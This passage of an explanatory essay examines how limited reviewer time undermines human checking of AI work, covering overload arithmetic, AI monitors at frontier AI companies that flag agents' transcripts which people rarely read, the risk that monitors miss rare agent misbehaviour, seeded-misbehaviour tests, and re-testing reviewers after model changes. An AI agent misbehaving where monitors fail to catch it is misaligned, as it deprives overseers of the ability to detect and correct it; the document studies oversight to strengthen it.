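V is the number of pieces to review, L is the time a proper review of one piece takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some pieces or rush.

A more accurate AI may let more errors through if an office orders more work than its reviewers have time to check. Suppose the manager has 50 hours a month and spends half an hour on each of 100 analyses. The AI gets 10 of them wrong, and the manager misses five. A new AI is wrong only 2% of the time, so the firm orders 1,000 analyses a month to cover every product as well as every shop. The manager still has time to check only 100. Of the 20 wrong analyses, the manager sees about two and catches one, so 19 get through, almost four times as many as before, even though the AI's error rate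 has fallen by four-fifths.

The firm may still be better off, since it has ten times as many analyses and the share of wrong ones has fallen from 5% to 1.9%. Naito answers that where a single failure can do severe damage, the number of failures is what matters.

If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay the same, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Slowing the growth of the load helps more, and the preprint server arXiv did so in 2026 by limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Naito also cites evidence that when a promotion cut patent examiners' hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

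Naito's argument is theoretical, and its growth rates are assumptions. It applies to fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can establish that the work is correct. An office can stay within its limit by ordering only as many analyses as it can use and check.

The companies that develop the most advanced AI passed the limit long ago. People there review less than 0.01% of what internal AI agents do, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume forces reviewers either to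 rubber-stamp the work or to hand the reviewing to more AI.

Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but it can't show what the monitors miss. Reading 50 random unflagged transcripts wouldn't reveal much about rare misbehaviour either, since the rate could be almost 6% even if all 50 were clean. Planting transcripts that contain known misbehaviour would be a better test.

### Why a new model needs a new decision

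A review rule based on one model's results can be wrong for the next. The new model's errors may be harder to spot, and as the AI improves, more of the work the manager rejects is correct. A more capable model can also make a system work worse. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, some teams reported that new models broke their agents, so they had to keep the old models running alongside the new ones.

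Small adjustments count as changes too. After physicians called many of its AI's referrals overly cautious, Doctronic said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would probably let more bad renewals through, and the 91% agreement figure would no longer describe the system in use. Nolla's agreement with Utah requires written approval for any change to the company's proposal, which guards against an untested model only if the proposal specifies the model. The agreement also expires after twelve months, so someone has to look at the evidence again, but a developer could replace its model several times in that period.

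The reviewer may also change. Naito recalls Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in unfamiliar ways, which are the failures they practise on least. A manager who no longer works through analyses may forget how they go wrong, and an assistant who rarely builds one may get worse at it. If the assistant's accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, the AI accuracy at which the manager's review breaks even would drop from 79% to 71%, even if the manager's judgment stayed the same.

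A lower catch rate after a change of model could mean that the errors are harder or that the manager has lost skill. Retesting the manager on seeded pieces kept from the old AI can show which. If the manager catches fewer of the old errors than before, the manager has lost skill, and regular practice on work with known answers may help. If the manager catches as many of the old errors as before but few of the new ones, the new errors are harder, and the manager needs better evidence or a specialist's help.

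A re-test can be short:

1. Keep the old AI in use until the test is finished.
2. Have a specialist check at least 100 random pieces of the new AI's work, and record its accuracy separately for routine and unusual cases.
3. Test the manager on seeded pieces from both the old and the new AI.
4. Have whoever redoes rejected work do some pieces with known answers by hand.
5. Use these figures to choose a rule for each kind of work.
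6. Decide in advance which audit result will bring back full review.

For the last step, the office might have a specialist audit 100 pieces a month and return to full review after finding three errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the specialist catches every error, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 8% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the rule would trigger full review in 88% of months.

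Suppose the re-test shows that the new AI gets 98% of ordinary shops right and 60% of shops with unusual leases. The manager catches only 31% of its errors and still rejects 20% of correct work, and the assistant still gets 60% right. Review would then add 2.6 points of accuracy on the unusual leases and subtract about 7.5 points on the ordinary shops. The manager should therefore review the analyses with unusual leases, and the specialist should audit a sample of the rest. With these error rates, the manager's review lowers accuracy once the AI gets more than about 70% right. If the next model gets 75% of the unusual leases right and nothing else changes, reviewing those analyses will lower accuracy too.
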